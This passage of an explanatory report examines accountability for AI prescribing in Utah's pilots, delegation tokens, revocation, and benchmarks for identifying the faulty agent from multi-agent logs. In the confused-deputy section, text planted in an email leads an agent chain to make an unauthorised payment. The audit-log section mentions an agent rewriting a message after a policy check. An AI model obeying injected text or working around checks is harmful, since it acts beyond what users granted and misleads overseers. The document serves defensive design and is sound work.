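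The doctor's name on a renewal will become harder to interpret as the pilot advances. In phase one, it means that a doctor looked at the case and approved the renewal. In phases two and three, it may appear on a renewal that no doctor has seen and perhaps none ever will. A pharmacist who does not know which phase applies to that medicine could wrongly assume that a doctor has checked the renewal. The nurse at UCSF made a similar mistake with an order that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved.

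The agreement's waivers protect Doctronic and its clinicians but do not relieve pharmacists of any duty. Pharmacists must still make every check that Utah law requires before dispensing, and the AI label does not replace any of them. The office says it designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. This keeps the process simple, but it also means that pharmacists make no new check to compensate for the loss of a doctor's prior review.

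A pharmacist can nevertheless add information that the software lacks. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the example of lisinopril, a blood-pressure medicine. Doctronic's system cannot measure the patient's blood pressure before renewing the prescription, but a pharmacist can. A reading at the counter would be the kind of second source that was missing in the invented case, though a busy pharmacist may not take one for a routine refill.

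### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. It must protect the office and the licensing division from claims arising from the pilot, and Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* separately relieves the state of responsibility for such claims. An injured patient would therefore bring a claim mainly against the company and the named doctor.

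Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, as Becker's reported from Politico, holds the AI system to the same standard of accountability as a doctor. This insurance helps patients only if they can bring a claim, which the company's terms of service appeared to rule out. In their May memorandum, the officials quoted a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and capped damages for each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At the introductory price of $4 a renewal, a patient's fees would exceed $200 only after more than 50 renewals in six months.

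The officials argued that Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgement that exposes a doctor to malpractice claims, because it took part in issuing prescriptions. They proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause without replacing it, stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists for renewals, and stop applying the cap to renewals. Courts may refuse to enforce terms like Doctronic's under general liability law, but a patient who reads them might never consult a lawyer.

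The state seems to have adopted the principle. According to the office's FAQ, companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms, and they must either carry insurance that covers the AI or self-insure. It is unclear whether Doctronic rewrote its terms of service, because the FAQ's list of changes to the Doctronic contract includes the new threshold for phase two and the two removed medicines but does not mention the terms.

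The office describes the named doctor as an accountable practitioner behind every order and maintains that the licensing standards for such professionals are "untouched". But the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. A doctor who reviews a renewal has a further role, so this protection probably matters most in phases two and three.

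A patient could still sue that doctor, but it might be hard to show that someone who never saw the case did anything wrong, unless the doctor had helped to write a faulty protocol. In practice, responsibility would move towards the company. There is a good argument for this because the company controls the software and can repair it, while the doctor may be able to do neither. But the state would do better to acknowledge that shift openly than to present the doctor named on the prescription as the one accountable.

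Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, raised a related objection in *JAMA Health Forum*. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also warned of scope creep, in which a company significantly changes an approved system without facing the same scrutiny again. The office has since addressed part of the first criticism with its rules on insurance and user terms, but the criticism still partly applies because of how named prescribers are treated.

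### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a refill is an occasion to reconsider a treatment. A doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and interactions, or may notice that the medicine no longer works. A patient who keeps refilling without that assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

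The state refused the next day. Officials replied that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was already meeting the normal standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic sent the state detailed monthly reports, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also said the board's role was advisory. The board could recommend a halt, but only the office or the company could end the agreement.

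The reply defended the pilot well as it stood in April, but did little to defend the later phases, in which a doctor no longer approves renewals in advance. The American College of Physicians objected to this change in a letter to the board's chair. It acknowledged the current review but opposed letting an AI system approve renewals without a doctor reviewing them and being accountable for them at the time. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, has raised similar concerns.

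Doctronic says its software checks more than a doctor normally does. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded the company, told Politico that it was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The software may well ask more questions than someone working through a queue of refill requests, but agreement rates do not show that it is safer. To show that, Doctronic would have to compare its patients' outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

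The board gained influence afterwards. It set up a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. This changed who oversees the doctors' reviews in the October pilots.

### Nolla Health and August AI

Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which software prescribes a new treatment instead of renewing an existing one. The patient photographs their face and fills in a medical history. The software scores the acne, chooses from eight creams and gels, and issues a prescription. The pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

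Human review again decreases in stages. HealthDay reports that a doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescriptions first and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the size of the second group as about 500. Nolla must also report adverse events within 24 hours and disclose how often its software agrees with the reviewing doctors.

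Starting treatment seems a bigger step than renewing it, and the office treats it that way. A Doctronic renewal builds on a decision a clinician has already made, and the software can check the dose against a label and a dispensing record. Nolla's software has only the photographs and the patient's account, so a mistaken diagnosis could go straight into the prescription. But a mistake by Nolla's software is likely to do much less harm. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, whereas a bad renewal of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed. By that measure, Doctronic's pilot is more dangerous to leave without prior review, even though its software has less freedom.

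Wenus also told the *Los Angeles Times* that each prescription would carry a clinician's name even though no person writes it. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before it is sent. After that, the named clinician may not have looked at the prescription, which is also a problem with Doctronic.

August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. Its software would refill medicines for people with long-term conditions, and a doctor would have to write any new prescription or change any dose. The company needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, even after it reaches a set number of patients.

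Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Doctronic's agreement has no such arrangement. Licensed doctors review the renewals, monthly reports include observations from the company's in-house physicians, and the office says it verifies the key figures. A doctor chosen by the board has less reason than a company employee to overlook a disagreement that might delay the next phase.

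## Delegation tokens that record who gave an agent its authority

In the later phases of Utah's pilots, the pharmacist cannot tell from the doctor's name on a prescription what that doctor approved. Engineers who build web services face a similar problem whenever one program calls another on a person's behalf. They handle it with access tokens, which are short digital records that a program presents to obtain data or a service. An authorisation server that the recipient trusts issues the token and normally signs it so that the recipient can detect any change. The token identifies the person it concerns, the actions it permits, the service that should accept it and when it expires.

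OAuth, a widely used framework for issuing these tokens, lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that extends OAuth. It adds a procedure by which a program can trade one token for another and keep a record of who acts for whom. Its examples involve web servers, but AI agents can use the same procedure.

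### Acting for a physician without posing as one

The standard covers both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, an agent receives a token that identifies only the physician, so a service that reads it cannot tell the agent from the physician. A delegation token names both. If the dispensing agent in the invented wrong-dose case had impersonated a physician, the pharmacy's records would show that the physician personally released 600 mg of paracetamol to a child. A token naming both would avoid that false entry, but the standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue one.

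Suppose that a physician starts the invented chain and the hospital uses delegation. The tokens would then change hands like this:

1. The authorisation server issues a token with the physician as its subject and the triage agent as the actor.
2. The ordering agent receives that token along with the patient summary. It sends the token to the authorisation server, together with a second token that proves its own identity.
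3. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one, in which the ordering agent is the current actor and the triage agent is a previous one.
4. The dispensing agent makes the same exchange and presents its new token to the medicine cabinet.

The cabinet would receive a record like this one, in which all the names are invented:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://cabinet.hospital.example",
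  "exp": 1791374460,
  "sub": "physician@hospital.example",
  "scope": "release:paracetamol",
  "act": {
    "sub": "dispensing-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "ordering-agent",
      "act": {
        "sub": "triage-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" is the physician, for whom the agents act. The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and each "act" nested inside it identifies an earlier one, so the innermost identifies the agent that acted first. The "iss" field is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service that should accept it, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. A token can also include a "may_act" field, which identifies a party that may become the actor. The authorisation server can use it to reject an agent that the physician never approved.

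### Why the earlier agents do not decide access

Under the IETF standard, a service such as the cabinet may base its decision to grant access only on the outer fields and the current actor. The standard describes the earlier actors as "informational only".

Suppose the hospital withdrew the triage agent an hour ago because it kept dropping units. The cabinet would find "triage-agent" in the innermost layer, but the standard does not let it refuse the request for that reason. The hospital would have to stop the chain at the authorisation server, which may reject an exchange that breaks its policy. Cabinets then do not need their own lists of faulty agents. But the server can refuse only when an agent asks for a token, so the cabinet would still accept a token that the dispensing agent obtained before the withdrawal.

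The nested layers identify the earlier agents, but the standard leaves out expiry times and intended recipients at those levels because they have no meaning there. The record above shows that the triage agent acted before the ordering agent, but not what limits the physician set for either of them or what data they exchanged. An investigator could get that information only from a log of the agents' actions.

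### A 500 mg limit and a 1,000 mg limit

An agent that passes on a task should not pass on more authority than it has. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, argue that it should pass on only the part that the smaller task requires. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules while agents run, expresses a related principle as an intersection, the set of permissions that every party in the chain holds:

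authority of agent k = A₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ

Here A₀ is the authority of the person who started the chain, and A₁ to Aₖ are the authorities of agents 1 to k. Adding an agent can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. If the intersection is empty, Besanson's system stops the work.

For a dose limit, the intersection is the lowest limit in the chain. The table shows the result for the 600 mg order under two different grants from the physician.

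| Highest single dose allowed by | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's grant | 500 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Triage agent, for requests it passes on | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Ordering agent | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| Dispensing agent | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg |
| **Limit for the whole chain** | **500 mg** | **1,000 mg** |
| **Result for the 600 mg order** | **Refused** | **Released** |

In case one, the cabinet refuses an order that the dispensing agent's own adult limit would have let through. In case two, every signature is genuine, the token is current and each agent stays within its limit, but the child is still due to get 600 mg instead of 270 mg. A token can prove that an agent had permission to act without showing that the action was correct. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the similar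 point that a valid token shows that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits the task.

Even the refusal in case one was partly luck. A 14 kg child weighs about 31 pounds, so the same mistake would produce an order for 15 × 31 = 465 mg instead of 210 mg, and the 500 mg limit would not block it. The limit would also block a correct dose of 540 mg for a 36 kg child. The physician could avoid both problems by authorising exactly 270 mg for this patient, but that would mean doing the ordering agent's calculation for it.

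### What a hospital would have to add

Adopting the standard would not be enough to give a hospital this protection. Token exchange allows the new token to be narrower than the old one but does not require it, so the hospital would have to program the intersection into its authorisation server. An ordinary OAuth scope is also only a list of permitted actions, with no standard place for a patient or a maximum dose. Surapani and colleagues describe an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that adds structured details about a transaction. The hospital could put the patient, drug and dose limit there, but the cabinet's software would have to check them.

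An agent can also request more authority than it needs, because the standard treats a request for several permissions at several services as covering every combination. An agent that asks to "read" and "release" at both the health record and the cabinet is asking for four permissions, although it may need only to read the record and release from the cabinet. Using a separate token for each service would keep the permissions apart.

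The intersection rule works well when a manager agent gives each worker a part of its own job, but less well in a pipeline of specialists, where the triage agent may have no authority to order or release medicine. A strict intersection would then leave the dispensing agent with no authority, and the chain would stop on every order. The example above avoids this by letting the triage agent pass on requests up to a limit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others, and a hospital could use them to let an agent pass on a permission that it cannot use itself. The hospital could also have the physician authorise each agent directly, but the nested record would then no longer show the path that the work took.

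Some actions need more than one person's consent. Besanson requires everyone's authority by default and makes designers declare any exception, such as an emergency rule that lets any senior clinician approve. This default is sensible for medicines because a system that accepts any single approval may proceed without the pharmacist's.

### Calls that lead back to no one

The nested record helps only if every agent preserves it. Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which a coordinating agent gives a sub-agent a partial account of the task, and the sub-agent then calls a service with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The service therefore cannot connect the call to the person who asked for it. In the hospital, the cabinet's record would contain only "dispensing-agent". Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft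 sell with their cloud services. These controls can restrict which tools an agent uses, but they don't transmit what the user delegated to the service at the end of the chain.

A system can also lose the link through an ordinary bug. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports three failures on a commercial AI platform, none of which involved an attacker:

- When a gateway failed to tie a session to one workspace, it silently switched to a wider, platform-wide login.
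- An entry point reported success even when it had failed to set up the workspace's limits, so the records showed a delegation that had never happened.
- Software extensions could present valid credentials although nobody had verified how they were built.

The engineers fixed the first two faults by making the system refuse access when the setup fails. The second fault is the most worrying for accountability, because an investigator who trusted the record would blame someone for exceeding a limit the system had never put in place. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from a single platform cannot show how common such faults are.

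### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its broader powers. Surapani and colleagues give an example. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning the read-only limit, and the finance agent, which has a valid payment credential, pays. The payment service cannot detect that the instruction came from the email and not from the user.

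The hypothetical hospital chain has the same weakness even without an attacker. The triage agent cannot open the cabinet, but the dispensing agent can, and it acts on whatever arrives through the channel for orders. If it opens the cabinet with its own credential, a careless message from upstream can get the cabinet opened even when the sender has no access to it.

The intersection rule is a good defence here. In the invoice example, the user granted only permission to read, so the intersection contains no right to pay and the payment fails. But the rule works only if the payment service checks the authority of the whole chain, and Besanson warns that tools often check the credential of the agent that calls them. Surapani and colleagues describe a stricter approach, object capabilities, in which a program can use only the permissions it has received for the task and has no general credential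 to misuse. They found no agent framework that enforces this approach from the user to the final tool.

Neither approach would have stopped the wrong dose in case two. The physician's grant covered a 600 mg release, so no agent exceeded the authority the physician had given.

### Stale grants and revocation

A grant can become out of date while a chain is still working. The physician might authorise paracetamol at 9:00 and withdraw the grant at 9:10 after seeing a worrying liver test. Tallam compares three times at which a system could check authority:

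| When the system checks | Effect in the hospital | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | It approves the chain at 9:00 and does not look again | It misses the withdrawal |
| At each access | It checks again when the dispensing agent opens the cabinet | The chain may stop halfway |
| Before delivering the result | It checks once the work is complete | It may have wasted the work, and a check after the release comes too late |

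For a medicine, the check at the cabinet matters most, because the hospital cannot take back a dose the child has swallowed. A chain that stops halfway is a much smaller problem, although someone has to notice that the child has not received the dose.

The dispensing agent's token could remain valid after the physician's original token is revoked, because an exchange under RFC 8693 creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. According to Jones and colleagues, a system may pass a revocation on to the new token, but the protocol does not generally do so.

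Short expiry times limit the damage an agent can do after its authority is revoked, but less so for fast agents. Tallam cites an analysis by Parakhin that found the number of unauthorised actions after a revocation grows with both the agent's speed and the token's lifetime. An agent that releases two orders a minute with a 30-minute token could release up to 60 after the physician withdraws the grant. A single-use token would allow at most one, however fast the agent is. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling every active token along the chain as soon as monitoring detects suspicious behaviour. Tallam cites a protocol by Chen that revokes authority within one second, but every service in the chain would have to support it.

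### What a summary leaves out

In the invented example, a token could have passed through the whole chain intact even though the summary lost the child's age and the unit of weight, because a token records authority and doesn't contain the clinical facts.

A summary can also make a limit impossible to check. Suppose the physician authorised up to 15 mg per kilogram of verified weight. The triage agent has the weight in pounds but no dose yet. The ordering agent has a dose and a weight without a unit, and the dispensing agent may not have the weight at all. Besanson proposes checking such limits as close to the final action as the necessary data allow, and referring the case to a person if they can't be checked. Here no agent has both the dose and a usable weight, so the order would go to a person. This would have prevented the overdose, provided the developers had written the limit so that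 the software treated a missing unit as missing data instead of assuming kilograms.

Besanson also warns against summarizing the record of what each agent did. If a coordinating agent reduces its workers' reports to "the system approved 600 mg", an investigator can no longer tell which agent chose the dose and under what authority.

### The liability firebreak

Tokens record who granted authority but do not determine who pays when an authorised action causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues start from a chain of contracts. If agent A gives work to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes and seeks compensation from C. The user at the start may be far from the agent that caused the harm and cannot reasonably investigate every subcontractor. They therefore propose a "liability firebreak", a point fixed in advance by contract at which an agent must do one of two things:

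- accept full liability for everything that happens downstream, without passing it back to the user
- stop, and ask the human principal for a new grant of authority

In the invented case, the proposal would clearly have helped the child's parents. If the ordering agent's developer had accepted liability at the first handoff, they would have had one party to pursue instead of several, each defending its own part. But the firebreak probably wouldn't have prevented the overdose, because the ordering agent did not question the number it received.

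An agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance means something only if a company or an insurer has agreed to back it. The companies would therefore make the real decision when they sign their contracts, well before any patient arrives. Tomašev and colleagues also describe escrow bonds, in which whoever takes on a task deposits money beforehand and loses it if a challenge succeeds. Bonds would suit small, quick jobs much better than medicine. If a hospital chain handled 1,000 orders a day and each bond stayed locked for 30 days, a bond of only $1,000 would tie up $30 million, yet $1,000 would cover little of the compensation for a seriously injured child. Insurance spreads the cost better because few orders lead to a claim.

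How often a firebreak would stop the work is harder to estimate, because *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes the mechanism without testing it. Some figures from other systems give a rough range:

| System | Cases sent to a person, per 1,000 | Review time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's delegation protocol, as reported by Tallam | 61 | About 6 hours |
| Besanson's simulated purchasing system | 160 | 16 hours |
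| Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah | 280 | 28 hours |

Besanson assumed the six minutes for purchasing staff, and doctors might need more or less. Besanson's figure of 160 also depends largely on choices built into the simulation, since it roughly equals the number of purchases above €50,000 plus the number from first-time suppliers. Chen's protocol blocked another 144 cases per 1,000 outright. Longer chains would stop more often. If each of three agents stopped independently in 6.1% of cases, about 17% of orders would stop at least once.

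None of these systems makes an agent choose between stopping and accepting liability, and that choice could push the rate to either extreme. A company that fears a large claim might make its agent stop on every order, which would return all the work to the physician. A company with cheap insurance might never let its agent stop. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too many requests can lead people to approve them without looking, as happened with the alerts at UCSF. They also warn against keeping a person in the chain merely to take the blame. A firebreak could have that effect if a company can avoid liability by sending a busy physician a request to approve.

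The content of the request therefore matters as much as its frequency. If the request showed only the dose, the physician would be as poorly placed to catch the error as the nurse at UCSF was. If it also showed the child's age, the recorded weight and the missing unit, the error would be fairly obvious. The hospital should also require the agent's owner to accept liability for the request's accuracy, so that the agent's stopping to ask does not transfer the whole risk to the physician.

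### Standards work and signed mandates

In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a June 2026 proposal to the IETF, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues try to make the nested record more reliable. They note that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but gives no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain over successive exchanges. They define six profiles, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient can see and in whether the chain is only declared or also verified. Partial disclosure has a legitimate use, since an outside supplier may not need to know which clinician or internal agent handled a patient. Prasad and colleagues addressed an April version to a different IETF working group.

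*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses a related problem, the lack of a consistent way to describe actors and their entity types across different kinds of tokens. A common format would help a hospital whose agents come from several companies. Both proposals are Internet-Drafts, so neither yet has the standing of RFC 8693. Unless renewed, McGuinness's draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 and the June draft on 17 December.

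Other proposals would tie authority to a single action. Tallam describes Prakash's tokens, which combine an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and a record of where those permissions came from. In Prakash's tests, checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The system also rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Surapani and colleagues caution that agreement on such designs comes from a small number of early sources, and that the field still lacks a common way to express what a person has asked an agent to do.

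Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital documents that a user signs to show what an agent may buy. A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later signs the conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. If someone disputes the purchase, the parties can compare it with the signed mandate.

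A medication chain could use both kinds of mandate. Signing the exact order resembles the first phase of Utah's pilots, while signing conditions in advance resembles the later phases. But a shopper can usually recognise a wrong basket or price, while a physician may not recognise that 600 mg is wrong without knowing the child's weight. A useful medical mandate would therefore include the weight, its unit and the time it was measured, along with the drug and dose. The cabinet could then multiply 15 mg/kg by 18 kg, get 270 mg and refuse 600 mg. But if the mandate recorded the weight as 40 kg, the physician would have signed for the wrong dose.

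## Tests of finding the faulty agent from the log

A token or a signed mandate can prove that an agent had permission to act, but an investigator also needs a log of what each agent received and did to find out which one made a mistake. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models find the faulty agent from such logs. The models identify the right agent in roughly half to two-thirds of cases and the right step much less often, partly because many logs leave out what one agent passed to the next.

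### What a log of a handoff must contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of an agent's work by its type, input, output, time and context. The context includes any approval and the chain of callers. The table adapts this description to a handoff, using the version of the invented wrong-dose example in which a physician starts the chain.

| Field | Entry for the first handoff | What an investigator could not tell without it |
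|---|---|---|
| Caller | Triage agent | Where the number 40 came from |
| Receiver | Ordering agent | Who acted on it |
| Content passed | "weight 40", exactly as sent | That the unit and age were missing |
| Authority used | The physician's grant for paracetamol | Whether the order exceeded the grant |
| Time | 09:02:14 | What each agent could have known by then |
| Outcome | Accepted without a question | Whether the ordering agent asked for the unit |
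| Parent task | Case 117 | Which child the handoff concerned |

The outcome field should also cover failed attempts. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval for the second version. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent complied with the check or got around it.

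More entries do not make up for a missing field. Suppose the hospital forbids agents from calculating a dose from a weight without a unit. If the log recorded only "summary sent", it would not show whether the agents obeyed the rule, however many entries it had.

Keeping such a log need not slow the agents much. Nian and colleagues report that software that intercepts each tool call, checks it and writes a signed record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. But it reliably recorded only the agent that made the call, not the full chain of agents that led to it. These results also come from the researchers who built the software, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

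### Accurate logs that omit the handoff

Suppose three firms built the three agents and the hospital's own software carries messages between them. The triage firm's log shows two summaries sent to the hospital at 09:02, both with "weight 40". One is for the 18 kg child, whose weight the agent had in pounds, and the other is for a twelve-year-old who weighs 40 kg. The ordering firm's log shows two requests received from the hospital at 09:03, each followed by an order for 600 mg.

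Every entry is true, but neither log shows which summary led to which order. The triage firm knows that one weight was in pounds but not how anyone used it. The ordering firm multiplied 40 by 15 and can't tell what the 40 meant. If the hospital's software had given each case a number and both firms had recorded it, an investigator could match the entries in seconds.

Nian and colleagues say gaps like this are normal in systems that several parties run, because people copy an agent's output into reports, emails and other software that don't keep track of where it came from. They say no one has yet worked out how parties with partial logs could reach a joint verdict without any of them holding the complete record.

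One partial remedy is to hide a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed every agent's identity, it still attributed 22–24% at the agent level, compared with 0–4% for other methods. It would probably not help with the wrong dose, because a message as short as "weight 40" has too few words to carry a reliable signal.

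### Two measures of a broken chain

*Auditable Agents* proposes two measures of how much of a chain of responsibility a log preserves. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log shows the whole chain, from the agent that carried out the action back to the person who started the work. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties that the log shows, counting back from that agent until the first gap.

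In the invented log below, the triage and dispensing agents recorded who called them, but the ordering agent did not.

| Action | True chain | Parties in the true chain | Parties the log reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the health record | Triage agent, physician | 2 | 2 |
| Send the summary | Triage agent, physician | 2 | 2 |
| Write the 600 mg order | Ordering agent, triage agent, physician | 3 | 1 |
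| Release the medicine | Dispensing agent, ordering agent, triage agent, physician | 4 | 2 |

The log reveals the whole chain for two of the four actions:

- Attribution completeness = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%
- Attribution chain depth = (2 + 2 + 1 + 2) ÷ 4 = 1.75

The log falls short on both completeness and depth because it is missing one field, the ordering agent's caller. Adding that field would raise completeness to 100% and depth to (2 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.75, the depth of a perfect log.

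Either measure can be calculated only by someone who already knows the true chain. A hospital could therefore use them to test its logging before it switches on a chain of agents, but they would be little use after an accident whose course nobody knows. Neither measure covers the content of the messages. A log could score 100% for completeness without containing the words "weight 40", so Nian and colleagues separately measure how many of the necessary details survive for each action.

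### The decisive error

Even a complete log does not identify the agent at fault. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that several later benchmarks have adopted or revised. Take a failed run and correct one agent's mistake at one step. Leave the earlier steps as they were, and adjust the later ones so that they follow correctly. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. If a run contains several, the earliest counts as the cause:

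(i\*, t\*) = the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which correcting agent i at step t turns failure into success

In the invented case, the triage agent's omission qualifies, because a summary with "40 pounds" would have led to an order for 270 mg. The ordering agent's failure to ask for the unit qualifies for the same reason. Whether the dispensing agent's release qualifies depends on what counts as success, because a refusal would have prevented the overdose but left the child without medicine until someone corrected the order. In either case, the triage agent is the faulty agent under the definition because it comes first.

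### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues turned this definition into a benchmark called Who&When. It contains logs of 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer practical questions, many of which required web searches. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the logs come from systems that an algorithm assembled, one for each question, and 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took them 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log.

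The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three ways of finding the fault. The percentages below are averages over both kinds of system, with and without access to the right answer to the question.

| Method | How the model reads the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | It doesn't | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All at once | It reads the whole log and names an agent and a step | 53.5% | 8.7% |
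| Step by step | It reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | It picks the half that contains the mistake, then halves that again | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best score for finding the faulty agent, 53.5%, and the best for finding the decisive step, 14.2%, come from different methods. A model that reads the whole log at once can compare the agents, but it is poor at locating one step in a long text. The best method for finding steps beat random guessing by less than three percentage points. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

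A developer may not need to know the exact step. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the right one, reading the whole log at once scored 43.1% on the Magentic-One logs. But this tolerance would make no sense for the invented chain, where an answer one step off names a different agent.

The methods worked better for finding patterns. All three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures across the Magentic-One logs. A developer can use that result to decide which agent to repair first, but a child's parents could not learn from it what went wrong with one dose.

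### Results from 2026

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. Its logs include everything each agent received, along with the agent's instructions and tools, while the logs in Who&When mostly show what the agents produced. The paper's best method used an agent that searched the log for suspect steps, then re-ran the system from the suspected step to test its guess.

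| Benchmark | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025), best of three methods | 184, mostly outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (2026), given the right answer | 220, full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TraceElephant (2026), not given the right answer | 220, full records | 60.6% | 27.6% |

The difference between the benchmark results doesn't cleanly measure progress, because the benchmarks used different failures, methods and rules for labelling the decisive step. The row where the method was given the right answer is probably the better guide to a medication accident, since people investigating an overdose usually know what the dose should have been. Even with the right answer, the method named the wrong agent in a third of cases.

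Results on the original Who&When logs are easier to compare. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark. A simplified version of its method, in which a language model screens the log directly, found the right step in 19.0% of the Magentic-One logs and 29.4% of the other logs. In the 2025 experiments, the best of the three methods with GPT-4o scored 8.8% on the Magentic-One logs and 25.5% on the others, although OpenAI's o1 model reached 13.8% on the Magentic-One logs.

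Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, a far larger successor. Its creators planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, so experts did not have to judge each log. However, planted errors may be easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to whether they caused the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier that read each step in isolation picked the planted error in 95–100% of runs from two of the systems. GPT-4.1 picked it in 58.8% of runs from one of them.

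The classifier was probably detecting signs that someone had altered the step. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural ones, a similar classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. Accuracy close to 100% on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method could be used to investigate a real accident. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that a method can also score well by guessing the position where errors usually occur, so the paper reports its own attribution scores as gains over such a guess.

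Papers that use Who&When Pro also select and score the runs differently:

- *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tests 1,750 multi-agent runs and leaves out single-agent runs, on which it considers the problem nearly solved.
- *DeFA* (2026) tests 300 runs and notes that some have more than one acceptable answer.
- *BLADE* (2026) withholds the right answer to the task and removes data that would reveal where the error was planted.

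### What fuller records add

Chen and colleagues tested how much a fuller log helps by removing information from it. When the searching agent saw only each agent's output, it identified the faulty agent in 54% of cases and the faulty step in 17%. With the inputs and the system description restored, it reached 66% and 30%. Re-running the system added another three percentage points for steps but less than one for agents.

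The invented case shows why the inputs matter. A log of outputs would show that the triage agent wrote "weight 40", but not whether it made the mistake itself by dropping the unit from "40 pounds" or passed on a mistake from a health record that never had a unit. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures in Who&When and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of them from the outputs alone.

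Early mistakes remain hard to find even with full records. In Magentic-One, the method located 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as dividing up a task badly, may have no visible effect until much later. The lost unit was this kind of mistake, because the order for 600 mg looked normal.

A single successful replay proves little, as does a single successful test after a repair, because a language model's responses vary. If the ordering agent asked for the unit in three out of ten uncorrected replays, the investigator would have to compare success rates with and without the correction.

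### Disputes over which error counts

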